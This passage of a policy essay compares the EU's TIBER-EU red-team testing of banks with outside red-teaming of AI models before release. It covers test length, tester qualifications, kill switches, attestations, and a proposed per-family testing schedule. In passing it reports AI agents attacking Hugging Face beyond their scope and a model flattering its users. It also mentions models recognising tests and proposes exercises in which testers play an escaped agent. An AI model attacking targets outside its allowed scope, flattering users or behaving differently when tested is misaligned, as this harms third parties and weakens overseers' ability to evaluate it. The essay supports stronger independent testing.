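| Summary and repair plan | up to 8 weeks | The bank explains what it will fix |

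A test that uses all this time lasts 62 to 65 weeks, plus the time the authority takes to read the reports. The attack takes up about a fifth of those weeks.

In the preparation stage, the bank lists its critical functions and gives a reason for each one it leaves out of the test. For each system in the test, it sets at least one "flag", a target such as gaining access to certain data. The bank's board and the authority must both approve the list.

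Only a small control team, the board, the hired companies and the authority know about the test. The staff who defend the bank's systems aren't told, because the European Commission expects they would be more alert than usual if they knew. Testers of AI models have the same problem when a model recognises a test, but a bank can avoid it by not telling its staff.

The intelligence company then proposes scenarios based on real attackers, and the head of the control team picks at least three. Together, the chosen scenarios must cover an interrupted service, corrupted data and leaked secrets. At most one can be based on an imagined future threat.

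During the attack, the testers report to the control team and the authority at least once a week. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network, so that they can test the next layer of defence. Suppose testers need 12 weeks on average to break in, with a constant chance of success. Without help, they would never get in during 37% of 12-week tests, and would learn nothing about the bank's inner defences. If the bank gave them a leg-up after four weeks, they would have at least eight weeks inside.

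AI developers give testers similar help when they provide a model without its filters. The banks' rules are stricter about reporting, because the testers' report must list every such leg-up, so readers can tell what the attackers achieved unaided. System cards should make this equally clear.

After the 12 weeks, the attack phase ends only when the control team, the testers, the intelligence company and the authority's test manager agree to stop, so the bank can't end it by itself. The end date at least doesn't depend on a product launch, although no statistical rule determines it.

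The defenders learn about the test only when the attack is over. The testers have four weeks to write a report, which must include the attempts that failed. The defenders then match each step of the attack with what they detected and the log entries that show it. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both sides replay it together and can try things that the testers didn't get to. (This is "purple teaming", because it mixes the red team with the blue.)

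Finally, the bank writes a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must give the cause, the fix, when the bank expects to finish it, who is responsible, and the risk of doing nothing.

### Who may attack a bank

An outside attack team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in this work and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and their company must supply five references and carry insurance. The intelligence team needs a manager with five years' experience and a colleague with two. In exceptional circumstances, a bank that can't find such people can hire others, but it must record how it will deal with the extra risk.

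The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate to each test. The ECB wants the manager to know about cybersecurity and to have experience in the sector and in running projects, but doesn't specify how many years.

The rules don't set a minimum number of tester-hours either. Three people working full time for 12 weeks would put in 1,440 hours, less than half the lowest estimate for Anthropic's private bounty, and the rules don't require them to work full time. The experience requirements probably matter more than extra hours would, because UK AISI's experts have quickly broken safeguards that withstood amateurs for days.

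The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, can't use their own employees as testers. Other firms can if the authority agrees, but the team must have at least three members who have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the past year. Every third test must use only outside testers, because a mixed team counts as in-house. The company that provides threat intelligence must always be external.

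The ECB gives good reasons for these limits. In-house testers are used to the bank's systems and know what its defences can detect. AI developers' own testers have the same weaknesses. OpenAI's test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack a forbidden target found nothing, while UK AISI's new test of a closely related fault found a good deal.

### Keeping a live test under control

A test on live systems can cause crashes, data loss or data leaks. Before the attack, the control team must assess these risks and discuss them with the test manager, and the bank should check that it can restore its systems from backups. The control team can halt the test at any time. It must also hear about every detection so that it can stop the bank's staff from treating the test as a real emergency.

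The testers' tools need kill switches tied to the agreed targets and dates. After the test, the testers remove whatever they installed and delete any passwords they collected. They may not attack systems outside the agreed scope, and their contracts should also forbid blackmail, threats and bribes.

Several of these controls would have helped OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but they depend on testers following instructions. A contract and the threat of losing their livelihood will restrain most professionals but not an AI agent, so an AI developer also needs a secure sandbox.

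### What the authority certifies

The authority takes part in every stage. It approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and can stop the bank from hiring unqualified testers. The bank remains responsible for the test and its consequences. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test, partly because the exercise is meant to help the bank learn.

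At the end, the authority issues an attestation, a signed document that lets authorities in other EU countries rely on the test. It lists the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack in days, whether the bank used in-house testers, and the documents the authority examined. The authority can refuse to issue an attestation if the bank breaks the rules. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the largest banks, adds that the ECB can end a test and require the bank to repeat it.

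The attestation doesn't certify that the bank is secure. The ECB says that a test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'", so a bank whose testers captured every flag can receive the same attestation as one whose testers captured none. Not having a pass mark seems right for a bank that is already open, because a bank that could be closed over the result would have a strong incentive to choose easy targets and weak testers. But before a developer releases an AI model, somebody has to decide whether the findings are bad enough to delay the release.

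### Evidence and criticisms

Outsiders can't judge how well the tests work. The reports are confidential because they could help real attackers. National authorities are supposed to look for patterns across tests and share them in a suitable form, but neither the regulation nor the framework gives figures for how much the tests cost, how many serious weaknesses they find, or when during the 12 weeks testers find them.

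The European Commission justifies the minimum length by saying that testers need enough time to carry out every phase of an attack, and that earlier tests suggest at least 12 weeks. This is a better explanation than the European AI code gives for its example of 20 business days, but the public can't check the experience behind it. Regulators hold the dated reports that would show whether testers still find weaknesses in week 11, and publishing anonymous totals from those reports would reveal little to an attacker.

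The ECB describes the tests as snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments, and notes that real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical restrictions. Twelve weeks in three years is also less than 8% of the time, and a bank can change its systems a great deal between tests. To make up for the testers' limited time, the ECB encourages banks to give them information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time. AI developers could use the same principle to decide what to tell outside testers about their filters.

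The ECB has also suggested that running a test from the binding legal standards alone would be challenging, according to *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. The ECB was recommending its own framework, but the claim is plausible because the regulation lists what each report must contain without explaining how to do the work well.

Another weakness is that the bank hires the testers and picks the scenarios. A testing company that wants more work has some reason not to embarrass its client. The authority's weekly contact and power to reject the plan reduce this problem but don't remove it.

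### How AI testing compares

| | Bank test | AI model before release |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the attack | at least 12 weeks | three working days to about four weeks in published outside tests |
| Choice of threats | outside company proposes, bank selects, authority approves | mostly the developer |
| Testers' experience | legal minimum | indicative in the European code |
| Decision to stop | bank, hired companies and authority agree | usually the developer's launch date |
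| Record of faults and fixes | report and repair plan for the authority | system card, and for the EU a Model Report |
| Official confirmation of the process | attestation | none |
| What the public sees | almost nothing | whatever the developer publishes |

Twelve weeks is 60 business days, which is three times the European code's example and 20 times what UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the banks, because a developer's own staff may attack a model for much longer than outsiders do. The gap is still large for work that is supposed to give an independent view.

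AI developers would gain a lot from outside threat intelligence. OpenAI largely relied on its own list of risks for GPT-4. An outside company could instead study how people already misuse models and what those people would want from a better one. But this works only for harms that have an attacker. A study of criminals wouldn't have revealed that GPT-4o flattered its users, because nobody was attacking them. A limit of one imagined scenario per test would also be too strict for AI, because many of the harms people fear most haven't happened yet.

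System cards give test results, but readers have to trust the developer's account of how the testing was done. An outside body could fill this gap by signing a one-page attestation that lists the dates of access, the versions tested, the number of testers and any restrictions on their work. It wouldn't have to judge whether the model was safe. Readers would no longer need a blogger to work out the testing periods from scattered documents.

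### Twelve weeks for a model that lasts ten

Developers now release models too often to fit a 12-week attack before each one. If such an attack had started the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it would still have been running when the company released Opus 4.6. The whole bank process takes more than a year, long enough for several model releases.

Banks keep operating during a test, and much of the process doesn't depend on a particular version of the software. A test takes 62 to 65 weeks, and more than half of that time passes before the first attack. An AI developer could do most of that preparation once per model family, along with a long attack on the safeguards its models share. Similarly, the bank rules let several firms in a group take one joint test if they use the same IT systems.

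| Once per model family | For every release |
|---|---|
| Outside study of likely attackers | Check whether new abilities change the threats |
| Hiring testers and setting up secure access | Give the same testers the release candidate |
| 12-week attack on filters, monitoring and the staff who respond to alerts | Repeat every attack that worked, then attack whatever has changed |
| Design of new tests, for example for deception | Run those tests on the version the public will get |

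The long attack could include an exercise against the company itself, in which testers play an escaped agent without the security staff's knowledge. This would show whether anyone notices the testers and stops them in time, which a test of the model alone can't show.

The word "family" is the weak point, because the developer decides what to call its models. A new long test should follow any large jump in ability, any major change to the safeguards and any new power to act outside the chat window, whatever the model is called. In Europe, the AI Office could decide when a new test is due, as banking authorities do when they ask for an earlier test.

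The 12-week attack test could continue after release if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can tighten the filters or withdraw the model when testers find something serious. If people can download the model, the full 12 weeks have to come before release, because the developer can't recall the copies.
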